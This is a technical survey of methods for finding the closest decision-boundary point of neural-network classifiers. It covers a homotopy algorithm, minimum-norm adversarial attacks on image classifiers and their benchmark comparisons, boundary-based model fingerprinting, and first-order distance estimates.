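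Another way is to add to the objective a penalty for fractional values. For an entry $r$ between 0 and 1, the penalty $r(1 - r)$ is zero at both ends and largest at one half. The penalty's weight can start at zero, so that the search moves freely between categories, and then increase until every entry is 0 or 1. A large weight at the start would hold each entry at its original value. The penalty creates new local minima even when its weight increases gradually, so the final categories may not be the best ones.

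### The homotopy algorithm

The NEOS Guide's *Homotopy Methods* recommends homotopy for difficult systems of equations. Standard methods require every step to reduce the error, so they can get stuck at a point where the error is not zero but no small step reduces it. The input (−1, 0) is almost such a point, because the gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate which direction would reduce the error. Homotopy methods are usually slower but more likely to reach a solution from a poor starting point.

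Yousefzadeh and O'Leary designed their version of homotopy to control the gradients and to give the solver a starting point that already satisfies the tie constraint. The method alters the network until the input is itself a flip point. It then restores the network in steps, tracking the flip point as that point moves away from the input.

Their networks use the error function erf, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A neuron with weighted sum $c$ outputs $\text{erf}(c/\sigma)$, where each layer learns its width $\sigma$ in training. The curve is almost a step when $\sigma$ is small and almost a straight line over the relevant range when $\sigma$ is large. The algorithm for finding a tie between classes $i$ and $j$ has three stages.

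1. **Reset the widths.** The user chooses a small number $\tau$, between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ in the experiments, and the algorithm computes $\gamma = \sqrt{\log(2/(\tau\sqrt{\pi}))}$. It then passes the input through the network one layer at a time. At each hidden layer it finds the largest weighted sum, ignoring signs, and sets the width to that sum divided by $\gamma$, or to $2/\sqrt{\pi}$ (about 1.13) if that is larger. It recomputes the layer's outputs with the new width before it moves on. If a width exceeds $2/(\tau\sqrt{\pi})$, each neuron in that layer gets its own width.

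2. **Shift the last biases.** The algorithm changes the constants added in the last layer so that classes $i$ and $j$ tie for the highest score at the input. Many shifts would do this, and it picks the one with the smallest l2 length. This is a convex quadratic programme, a type of problem that has no false local minima and that standard software solves reliably.

3. **Restore the network.** The algorithm returns the widths and biases to their trained values in $\eta$ equal steps. At each step it runs an ordinary solver for the closest flip point, starting from the previous step's solution. The last step uses the original network, and its solution is the answer.

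Suppose two classes score 5 and 1. The second stage lowers the first class's bias by 2 and raises the second's by 2, so both score 3. If a third class scores 4, it would have the highest score after this shift, so the smallest valid shift brings all three scores to 10/3.

Yousefzadeh obtained the best results with $\eta$ between 1 and 10. More steps keep each starting point close to the next solution but require more solver runs. With $\eta = 1$, the method uses only the original network, which is the same as running the solver directly from the input.

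A network with one feature shows how the stages work together. Suppose its score gap is $\beta + \text{erf}((1.5 - a)/\sigma)$, where $\beta$ is the difference between the two biases in the last layer. Training has set $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and the input is $a = 0$. The slope of the gap there is about $10^{-15}$, too small to guide a solver. With $\tau = 10^{-5}$, the first stage sets the width to 1.13 and the second sets $\beta$ to −0.94, which makes the input a tie. Five steps then restore the network:

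| Step | Width $\sigma$ | Bias difference $\beta$ | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.13 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.65 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.36 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.08 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.62 |

At the start of the first step, where $a = 0$, the slope is about 0.1 instead of $10^{-15}$, which is large enough for the solver to determine a search direction. By the time the curve is steep again, the search is already close to the flip point.

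### How strong the slope bounds are

Both the March 2019 paper and the thesis state that the first stage keeps the slope of each neuron between $\tau$ and 1, except when a layer's weighted sums are extremely large. The upper bound is correct. The slope of $\text{erf}(c/\sigma)$ with respect to $c$ is

$$\frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-c^2/\sigma^2},$$

which is largest at $c = 0$, so any width of at least $2/\sqrt{\pi}$ keeps it at or below 1.

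The lower bound on the slope is $\tau/\sigma$, which is weaker than the stated bound of $\tau$. The rule for the width ensures that $|c|$ is at most $\gamma\sigma$, so the exponential factor is at least $e^{-\gamma^2} = \tau\sqrt{\pi}/2$. Multiplying this by $2/(\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$ gives $\tau/\sigma$. The stated bound would be correct for the slope with respect to $c/\sigma$, which may be how the error arose.

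Even so, changing the width helps greatly. With a width of 1, a neuron whose weighted sum is 20 has a slope of about $10^{-174}$. With $\tau = 10^{-5}$, the algorithm sets the width to 5.9, which raises the slope to about $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. A larger width would raise it much further. For a given weighted sum $c$, the slope is greatest when the width $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}\,|c|$, which here gives a width of 28 and a slope of 0.024. Bounds on single neurons also don't prevent the gradient of the whole network from vanishing, since a product of twelve small slopes is still tiny and the weights also affect the result.

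The rule for giving neurons their own widths contains another error. It divides the weighted sum by $\gamma$ without taking the sum's absolute value, so any neuron with a negative sum gets the minimum width. For a sum of −10, this gives a slope of about $10^{-34}$, whereas using the absolute value would give a width of 2.9 and a slope of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. The error would rarely matter, because with $\tau = 10^{-5}$ the rule applies only to layers that contain a weighted sum above about 385,000.

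These errors affect how easy the search is but not whether its result is valid. The last step solves the problem for the original network, so any point that satisfies that problem's constraints is a true flip point, whatever widths the algorithm started with.

### Why homotopy can miss the closest point

The two-ReLU example can show both a success and a failure. Changing a ReLU's width only rescales its output, so we instead give negative inputs a slope that starts at 1, which makes the network linear, and falls to 0 in five equal steps. Over the same steps, the constant in the score gap goes from −1, which makes (−1, 0) a tie, back to 2. The flip point moves from (−1, 0) to about (−0.80, 0.24), (−0.65, 0.59), (−0.59, 1.03), (−0.69, 1.54) and finally (−1, 2). This last point is the closest flip point, and the search found it from an input where the original gradient is zero.

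If the input is (−0.5, 0), the same procedure with a starting constant of −0.5 ends at (−0.5, 2), again at distance 2. But the slanted piece of the boundary is now closer, with a tie at (0.75, 1.25), only 1.77 away. The path never reaches that piece because $a$ stays negative throughout, so homotopy follows one local minimum and misses a better one that has appeared elsewhere.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's algorithm uses the simplest form of continuation, described in *A Homotopy Method Based on Theory of Functional Connections* (2019), in which the parameter changes steadily in one direction and each search starts from the previous solution. The algorithm can also fail if the path goes off to infinity or reaches a limit point, where the path may turn back and leave no nearby solution for the next value of the parameter. More elaborate methods can follow the path around such a turn, but they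 could still miss a closer minimum elsewhere.

In March 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary argued that their flip points were useful even without a guarantee that they were the closest, citing the small distances to some of the points and the results obtained with them. This supports using the points in practice but gives little indication of how much closer the boundary might be.

### Solution quality and running time

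The thesis compares the homotopy algorithm with the other solvers on 1,000 randomly chosen people from the Adult Income test set. For each person, Yousefzadeh divided the distance found by the other solvers by the distance found by homotopy. The ratio was very close to 1 for nearly 60% of the people. Most of the rest had ratios between 1 and 7, so homotopy had found a closer flip point. The other solvers very rarely found a closer one, and the ratio never fell below 0.95. They found no valid flip point for 1.4% of the people, whereas homotopy always found one.

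These results also weaken the argument that agreement between solvers is evidence that they have found the closest point. The solvers almost always agreed on the ship and plane images, but on data with many categories the general-purpose solvers often stopped too far away. On the Adult Income data, they overestimated the distance to the boundary for a large share of the people, in some cases by a factor of seven.

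Homotopy took an average of 8.98 seconds per person on a 2017 MacBook, compared with 0.33 seconds for the other solvers. Yousefzadeh considered the extra time worthwhile, but a 0.33-second solver could run 27 times in the same period from different starting points, and some of those runs might also find closer flip points. Giving both methods equal time would show how much of the improvement comes from homotopy itself. For networks with continuous inputs and two classes, Yousefzadeh reports in the thesis that homotopy and the other solvers found similar flip points, so the slower method has little benefit there.

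The networks in the first flip-point experiments were small. The March 2019 paper lists the size of every layer, from which the number of weights and biases follows:

| Data | Inputs | Weights and biases | Time per flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 100 | about 1.2 million | under 1 second |
| CIFAR-10 ships and planes | 2,304 | about 1.8 million | under 1 second |
| Adult Income | 107 | about 57,000 | about 5 seconds |
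| Wisconsin breast cancer | 30 | about 2,800 | under 1 second |

The image classifiers took wavelet coefficients as input instead of pixels. These coefficients describe an image's patterns at different scales. For MNIST, keeping only the most significant coefficients reduced the number of features from 784 to 100. Computing the closest flip point took longest for the Adult Income network because of its categorical features, even though the network was one of the smallest.

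The largest computation in each iteration is the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input. Yousefzadeh points out that this takes slightly less computation than the gradient of the training error with respect to the first layer's weights for one example. Training computes gradients for every layer over thousands or millions of examples, so finding one flip point takes far less computation than training the network. At 8.98 seconds each, finding flip points for all 32,561 people in the Adult Income training set would take more than three days on one laptop, compared with about three hours at 0.33 seconds each. Each search is independent, so several computers can share the work.

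### Larger networks

The same approach has since worked on networks more than a hundred times larger. *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2025) uses IPOPT to find the smallest change to an input, in the l1 norm, that makes an MNIST network assign a chosen wrong digit a softmax score of at least 0.6. This is nearly the closest flip point problem, except that the target is slightly past the boundary. The networks had smooth activation functions and between 167,000 and 274 million parameters.

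Researchers compared two ways of giving the network to the solver. The full-space version treats the output of every neuron as a separate variable, with equations that link each layer to the next. The reduced-space version gives the solver only the network's outputs and their first and second derivatives, which a graphics processor (GPU) can compute quickly.

| Parameters | Full-space | Reduced-space | Reduced-space with GPU |
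|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| 1 million | 348 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| 5 million | 11,536 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s | 12 s |
| 70 million | not reported | 58 s | 8 s |
| 274 million | not reported | 45 s | 3 s |

The largest network took only 3 seconds because the solver needed only 28 iterations, compared with 149 for the 18-million-parameter network. In the full-space version, nearly all the time was spent solving a system of linear equations at each step, and this system grows with the network. In the reduced-space version, the system stays the same size however many layers the network has.

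The solutions are still only local. On the 5-million-parameter network, the full-space version found a change of size 6.1 and the reduced-space version found one of size 5.9, so the first is not the minimum and the second may not be either. Parker and colleagues note that the reduced-space version is unsuitable for global optimisation because a global solver needs access to the equations inside the network.

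The number of inputs may limit the method more than the number of parameters does. The solver uses a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every input. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the table has about 307,000 distinct entries. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, it would have about 11 billion and take up some 90 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. Parker and colleagues recommend tests with larger inputs, though their stated concern is the time needed to move data between processors. Adversarial attacks on image networks generally avoid the table by using only gradients.

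## Adversarial attacks that search for the same point

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that alters an input until a classifier gets it wrong. Some attacks look for the smallest such alteration, so they in effect search for the closest flip point. Researchers have published many of these attacks since 2013, mostly to test how secure image classifiers are, and they run on full-size networks that classify colour photographs.

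### Why both searches have the same answer

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, define the minimal perturbation of an input $x$ from class $c$ as the smallest change $\delta$ for which

$$\max_{l \neq c} s_l(x+\delta) \geq s_c(x+\delta).$$

The inequality allows ties, so the closest flip point satisfies it. No closer input satisfies it, because class $c$ has the strictly highest score at every input nearer than the boundary.

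Other definitions, including the one in *DeepFool*, require the class to change. As with counterfactuals, no smallest change to the input then exists. The distance to the boundary is still the infimum of the sizes of these changes if some inputs arbitrarily close to the closest tie are classified differently from the original input.

These definitions accept any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead aim at one target class at a time. They note that running such an attack for every target and keeping the closest result gives an untargeted attack that is usually more accurate but slower. The smallest distance over all targets is the boundary distance, but the closest point for a single target may be a tie between that target and a class other than the original. In the loan example with scores $-a$, $1$ and $a$, a low-risk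 loan at $a = -2$ first becomes high-risk after a change of 3, at $a = 1$, where medium and high tie. The smallest distance over both targets is 1, to the tie between low and medium.

Most attacks search for an input that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one, while a flip point depends only on the predicted class. The two distances therefore agree only for inputs that the classifier gets right. If the classifier is already wrong about an image, the attack distance is zero, but the image is still a positive distance from the boundary. Carlini and Wagner point out that attacking a classifier with 80% accuracy requires no change to 20% of images.

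### Smallest change or most damaging change

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main problems that attacks solve. A minimum-norm attack minimises the size of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|$, subject to a change of class. A fixed-budget attack doesn't look for the smallest change. It minimises the softmax score of the true class subject to $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$, where the user chooses the budget $\varepsilon$.

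The tumour at (4, 2) has an l2 distance of 4 to the boundary, so a fixed-budget attack cannot change its class with a budget of 3. With a budget of 6, the best point for the attack is (7.6, 6.8), at distance 6, where the malignant score is 1 higher than the benign score. The attack continues past the boundary because every further step lowers the benign score relative to the malignant one.

Rony and colleagues explain that the fixed-budget problem is easier because, after each gradient step, the algorithm can use a simple formula to move the input back within the permitted distance. There is no such formula for moving an input back into the set of misclassified inputs, whose shape depends on the whole network.

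A fixed-budget attack can estimate the boundary distance if the user runs it at different budgets to find the smallest one at which it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack needs only one run, and its result also shows whether the attack would succeed at any given budget.

### How the main methods move

A small example separates the methods. Suppose the score gap is

$$g(a, b) = (1 - b)\,e^{a}$$

and the input is (0, 0), where the gap is 1. The boundary is the straight line $b = 1$, so the closest flip point is (0, 1), at distance 1. Decreasing $a$ also reduces the gap but never closes it, so the gradient at the input points a search in a misleading diagonal direction.

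DeepFool replaces the scores with their linear approximation at the current point. It applies the linear distance formula to each rival class, moves to the nearest approximate boundary, and repeats. From (0, 0) it goes to (−0.5, 0.5), then (−0.7, 0.9), then about (−0.71, 0.999). It approaches the boundary at a distance of 1.23 from (0, 0) but doesn't cross it. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to cross the boundary, which increases the distance to 1.25.

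DeepFool's path drifts left, and no later step corrects this. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the steps do not add up to the shortest change from the input. Croce and Hein criticise DeepFool for this, and *DeepFool* acknowledges that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the optimum.

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the class with a penalty. For a target class $t$ and the l2 norm, their attack minimises

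$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\left(\max_{i \neq t} s_i(x+\delta) - s_t(x+\delta),\ 0\right).$$

The penalty is the amount by which the target class's score falls below the highest other score, and it is zero once the two scores are equal. In the example, a weight of $c = 1.9$ puts the minimum at about (−0.15, 0.82), short of the boundary. At any weight of 2 or more, the minimum is exactly (0, 1). The squared penalty that Wachter and colleagues used for counterfactuals reaches its target output only as the weight grows without limit, whereas this penalty does so at a finite weight.

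Too large a weight can harm the search in practice, though not in theory. Gradient descent spends its first steps reducing the penalty, however much distance that adds, and may end at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest weight that succeeds, running up to 10,000 gradient descent steps for each weight. In their tests, the distance this weight gave was within 5% of the best weight's result 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The search has to be repeated for each image because the best weight varies widely. Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 1/2,048 to 32 on handwritten digits.

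DDN, the attack that Rony and colleagues propose, needs no penalty weight. It keeps the altered input on a sphere around the original and changes the radius as it goes:

1. Take a step of set length in the direction that most increases the classification error.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current input is misclassified, and enlarge it by 5% if not.
3. Move the new point straight towards or away from the original until it lies on the sphere.

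The method works because the smallest sphere that reaches the boundary touches it at the closest flip point. In the example, that sphere has radius 1 and touches the boundary at (0, 1). Near the closest flip point, the radius alternately grows and shrinks. Each growth and shrinkage together multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the estimate improves slowly.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other norms with an attack called FMN. FMN allows the altered input to lie anywhere inside a ball of the current radius, because forcing it onto the ball's surface hampers the search under norms such as l1. Until it finds a misclassified input, FMN sets the radius from a first-order estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, it adjusts the radius by ever smaller percentages, which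 reduces oscillation across the boundary. Pintor and colleagues say that FMN tends to converge to a good local optimum. None of these methods can guarantee a global one.

FAB, Croce and Hein's attack, corrects DeepFool's drift. Like DeepFool, it builds a linear approximation of the boundary at the current point, but it projects both the current point and the original input onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever the class changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. In the example, each backward step removes a tenth of the leftward drift, and the search settles on a distance within 1% of the true one.

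Most of these attacks start at or near the original input. The Brendel-Bethge attack, from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), starts at a misclassified image far away and follows the boundary towards the original. Gradients near the boundary are more likely to be informative, whereas the gradient at a confidently classified input may be close to zero. But the attack needs a misclassified image to start from, and Pintor and colleagues note that each step involves solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem.

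All six methods return an input on the far side of the boundary or exactly on it. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by up to 2%. FAB finishes with three rounds of interpolation on the line back to the original, which bring its result almost onto the boundary. Carlini and Wagner round pixel values to the 256 levels that an image file allows, which moves the result slightly. Every reported distance is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, so running more attacks and keeping the closest result can improve the estimate but never worsen it.

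### The 2019 comparison

In August 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared their flip-point solver with a fixed-budget attack on their network for classifying images of ships and planes. The attack's budget of 0.5 in the l2 norm came from recent work on adversarial examples. For one ship image, the solver found a flip point at a distance of 0.178, while the attack returned an image classified as a plane at a distance of 0.494. The directions of the two changes differed by 12.7 degrees. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that the attack underestimates how vulnerable the network is.

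We would expect this result from a fixed-budget attack. The attack could go as far as 0.5 and used almost all of that distance, just as it would for the tumour. Its direction was fairly good. If the boundary were flat near the flip point, a line 12.7 degrees off the flip direction would cross it at 0.178 / cos 12.7°, or about 0.182. Nearly all of the difference between 0.178 and 0.494 would then come from going past the boundary, and bisection would remove it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not give the crossing distance, but they report that the line to the attack's image crosses the boundary at much less than 0.494 and that this crossing gives a much better measure of vulnerability.

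Their second image was 2.14 from its closest flip point. They say that the attack's problem has no feasible solution with a budget of 0.5. More exactly, the attack can still minimise its loss within that distance, but if 2.14 is close to the true minimum, no image it can return has a different class. The criticism is fair here, because a failed attack at 0.5 doesn't show whether the boundary is 0.6 or 2.14 away, and distances varied so much between images that no single budget suited them all.

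This comparison does not show that flip-point solvers beat attacks in general, because it leaves out attacks with the same goal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write that DeepFool and two similar methods "do not attempt to find the closest points on the decision boundaries". That is a defensible description of how DeepFool moves, but it is wrong about the method's aim, since the first equation in *DeepFool* defines the minimal perturbation, which the algorithm is designed to approximate. Carlini and Wagner had also stated the minimum-distance problem three years earlier and built their attack to solve it accurately, but the August paper does not cite them.

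Whether flip-point solvers find closer points than good minimum-norm attacks remains an open question. The obvious test is to run a flip-point solver and several such attacks on the same network and compare the distances they find. The August paper tests only the fixed-budget attack and first-order estimates, and the main attack benchmarks compare attacks with one another. The nearest thing to this test is an early experiment in *DeepFool*, which compared DeepFool with the 2013 method of Szegedy and colleagues, a general-purpose optimiser with a penalty. On a small digit network, DeepFool's average change was 20% of the image's length, compared with 25% for the optimiser, and it took 0.11 seconds per image instead of more than 4. This is little evidence of how interior-point solvers that impose the tie as a constraint would perform.

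### Which attacks find the smallest distances

Rony and colleagues measured average l2 distances for three attacks on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset and pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time for 1,000 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 90,000 steps | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 1.6 hours |
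| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 1.969 | 0.180 | 0.380 | not reported |

With 100 steps, DDN's average distance came within 5% of Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and was smaller on the other two datasets. The averages cover only successful attacks, which makes DeepFool look better, since it failed on a quarter of the MNIST images. On ImageNet, however, DeepFool had the smallest median distance, 0.27 compared with 0.32 for the longer DDN run. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 brightness levels at every step, which may explain part of the difference. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over an ImageNet image would alter each value by less than a third of the amount needed to survive rounding.

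The differences are larger on networks trained to resist attacks. On one such MNIST network, the average distance was 4.96 with DeepFool, 2.08 with Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 with DDN. Keeping the smallest result for each image lowered the average to 1.69, so even DDN overestimated the average distance by at least 9%.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image networks. They limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. For each image they recorded the smallest distance any attack found, and they scored each attack by how closely its distances matched these minimums.

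A score of 100% means that the attack matched the record for every image. A lower score doesn't give the percentage by which the attack overestimated the distances, because it is based on how far each result lies below the largest record. Suppose the records for two images are 1 and 3. The best possible total is then (3 − 1) + (3 − 3) = 2. An attack that finds distances of 1.2 and 3 has a total of 1.8 and scores 90%, although it overestimated the first distance by 20%.

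These are some of the l2 results on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Score | Passes per image | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9% | 1,996 | 278 s |
| APGD, repeated at different budgets | 92.9% | 1,530 | 709 s |
| FMN | 90.8% | 1,996 | 275 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 40.6% | 511 | 21 s |
| DeepFool (ART library) | 32.3% | 1,610 | 318 s |
| Brendel-Bethge (Foolbox library) | 30.9% | 660 | 112 s |

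APGD is a fixed-budget attack that tied for first place, which shows that searching over budgets can work as well as minimizing the distance directly, though here it took two and a half times as long as DDN. Under l-infinity, a version of APGD that aims at several target classes came first with 97.6%. Neither Carlini-Wagner nor FAB made the top five under l2. The limit of 2,000 passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a large disadvantage, since it computed more than 20,000 gradients per image in the earlier tests.

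The Brendel-Bethge attack's score probably reflects the implementation more than the algorithm. With no limit on distance, an attack should always find some misclassified image, but this implementation found one for only 38% of the images. Cinà and colleagues found large gaps between versions of other attacks too. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the ART version about 26%, because ART restarts the attack five times by default and so runs out of passes early. Under l2 on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which uses a different default loss, scored 95.9%. The choice of library can therefore change an estimated distance more than the choice of algorithm.

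Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient before each step, so the step length does not depend on how steep the scores are. This deals with the tiny and huge gradients that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tried to control by changing the network's activation functions. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

No attack scored 100%, so the next improvement was to combine them. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues presented a method for dividing a set number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks. The method starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly gives more to the attack that would improve the combined score most per extra pass. The candidates include random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 attack-resistant networks and tested them on 13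 others.

They compared the results with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that most rankings of robust networks rely on. The average scores on the 13 test networks follow from the figures they print for each network:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 passes | Combination, 12,000 passes | Networks where 12,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
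| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and interpolated between them. It does better when judged at its standard budget, where it was stronger than the combination under l-infinity by an average of 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy, though weaker under l2 by 1.5 points. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network whose robust accuracy against changes of length up to 3 was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. AutoAttack therefore missed a boundary within a distance of 3 for at least 48 of the 1,000 images.

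DDN, the l2 winner in the 2024 benchmark, received no passes in the l2 combinations. An attack improves a combination by finding closer points where the others fail, and DDN's best results probably overlapped with theirs. A flip-point solver could be considered for the same combinations, since the selection method needs only a distance for each image.

The scores compare each attack with the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found, and the true boundary may be closer. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so they may fail in the same cases. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are unreliable for networks that hide or distort their gradients.

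### Boundary points as fingerprints

Points near the boundary can also help identify a stolen network. Two networks trained separately on the same data usually agree on ordinary images, but their boundaries differ. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) use the Carlini-Wagner attack to find a boundary point for each of a set of confidently classified training images. They then multiply the change $\delta$ by a factor $\tau$ greater than 1, so that each resulting image, the fingerprint, lies just beyond the boundary. If a suspect network gives enough of these fingerprints the same unusual labels as the owner's network does, it is probably a copy.

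The factor has to satisfy two conditions. A thief may retrain or prune the network, which shifts each score by up to some amount $\epsilon$. Just past the boundary, the new class leads by roughly the slope of the score gap, $k$, times the extra distance $(\tau - 1)\|\delta\|$. This lead must exceed $2\epsilon$, because one score may fall while the other rises, so

$$\tau > 1 + \frac{2\epsilon}{k\,\|\delta\|}.$$

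The other condition is that independent networks should still give the fingerprint its original label. Suppose that at the original image, these networks score that label at least $m$ above any other, and that each score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The label's lead can then shrink by at most $2L\tau\|\delta\|$, so $\tau$ must be less than $m / (2L\|\delta\|)$. Yang and colleagues estimate these quantities from a few sample networks and discard any image for which no value of $\tau$ meets both conditions. They deliberately use loose estimates because strict ones left no usable fingerprints.

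They tested the fingerprints on 120 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 network and 120 independent networks. A randomly chosen copy matched more fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent network 95.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best of six earlier methods. The figure fell to 75.6% for copies made by distillation, in which the thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's outputs.

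## Quick estimates of the distance and the effect of curved boundaries

The first-order estimate of boundary distance treats the network as linear and applies the linear distance formula. It needs only the scores and their gradients at the input, so it is fast enough to compute for every training image, whereas an attack may pass an image through the network thousands of times to find one distance. Elsayed and colleagues used the estimate to train networks with larger margins, and *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) compares it with DeepFool as a way to predict test accuracy. The estimate's own accuracy depends on the network, the distance to the boundary, and which of the network's outputs goes into the formula.

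### Deriving the estimate

Let $g$ be the score gap between the predicted class and a rival. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero and choosing the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies the equation gives

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|g(x)|}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*},$$

with the same dual norm as in the linear formula. If there are several rival classes, the smallest of their estimates is the estimate of the boundary distance. DeepFool's first step has the same length.

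*Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the error term in a similar derivation. Take a direction $d$ of length one that reduces the gap, and suppose the first tie along it is at distance $\epsilon$. Let $r$ be the actual gap at the tie minus the gap that the straight-line approximation predicts there. Then $g(x) + \epsilon\, \nabla g(x) \cdot d + r = 0$, so

$$\epsilon = \frac{g(x) + r}{-\nabla g(x) \cdot d}.$$

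The first-order estimate leaves out $r$. If the gap shrinks more slowly as the input moves away from $x$, $r$ is positive and the estimate is too small, while if the gap shrinks faster, the estimate is too large. An attack always gives an upper limit on the boundary distance, but the first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Turning it into a guarantee requires a bound on $r$.

The gap $(1-b)e^a$, used earlier to compare attacks, is an example of this error. At the input (0, 0) the gap is 1 and its gradient is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the l2 estimate is 0.71. The true distance is 1. A straight line in the estimate's direction reaches the boundary only at distance 1.41, because the gap shrinks more and more slowly along the way. The boundary here is straight, so the error comes entirely from the changing slope of the gap.

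The estimate can also be too large, as it is for the one-feature network from the homotopy example. The network's gap at the input is 1.5 and its slope there is about $10^{-15}$, so the estimated distance to the boundary is over a thousand trillion, while the actual distance is 1.62.

### Scores or softmax outputs

Softmax does not move the boundary, but it does change the first-order estimate. With two classes, the difference between the softmax scores is $\tanh(g/2)$. Dividing this by its own gradient gives

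$$\frac{\sinh(g)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}$$

instead of $g / \|\nabla g(x)\|_*$. Since $\sinh(g)$ is larger than any positive $g$, linearising the softmax outputs always gives the larger estimate. The difference grows quickly with confidence, as these figures for a linear gap with a slope of 1 show:

| Score gap | Larger softmax score | Estimate from scores (exact) | Estimate from softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
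| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 11,013 |

For the tumour at (4, 2), the estimate from the scores is 4, which is the correct l2 distance, while the estimate from the softmax outputs is 7.3. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the score estimate at 4 but raises the softmax estimate to about 49 million. If only the softmax outputs are available, taking their logarithms avoids this problem, because $\ln z_1 - \ln z_2$ equals the score gap.

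### The ships-and-planes test

In August 2019 Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared the estimate with the flip points they had computed for their ship and plane images from CIFAR-10. The network had 12 hidden layers, narrowing from 700 neurons to 40, and about 1.65 million weights and biases. It used the erf activation function and took 200 wavelet coefficients of each image as input. Its test accuracy was 84.05%, which is low for two classes, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary say that using more coefficients or training on the flip points could raise it to nearly 95%.

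The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images less than 0.01 from the boundary, and by a factor that could reach 20 or more for images farther away. Searching along the gradient direction was much more accurate, giving distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point.

The estimate is 20 times too small because it assumes that the output keeps falling at its initial rate. The initial slope must therefore be 20 times steeper than the average slope on the way to the boundary. A poor direction cannot explain the error, because the search uses the same direction and is nearly right.

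Yousefzadeh and O'Leary do not say whether they linearised the scores or the softmax outputs, but their wording suggests the softmax outputs. The August paper says its results use softmax outputs, and Yousefzadeh's thesis defines the network's output as the softmax scores and derives their gradient.

The numbers make this reading harder to accept. Linearising softmax outputs makes the estimate larger, so it cannot explain why the estimate was too small. If the estimate did use softmax outputs, the slope of the underlying score gap must have fallen even more sharply than if it used scores. For an image with a softmax score of 0.99, a 20-fold shortfall would mean that the gap initially fell about 215 times as fast as it did on average, compared with 20 times if the estimate used scores.

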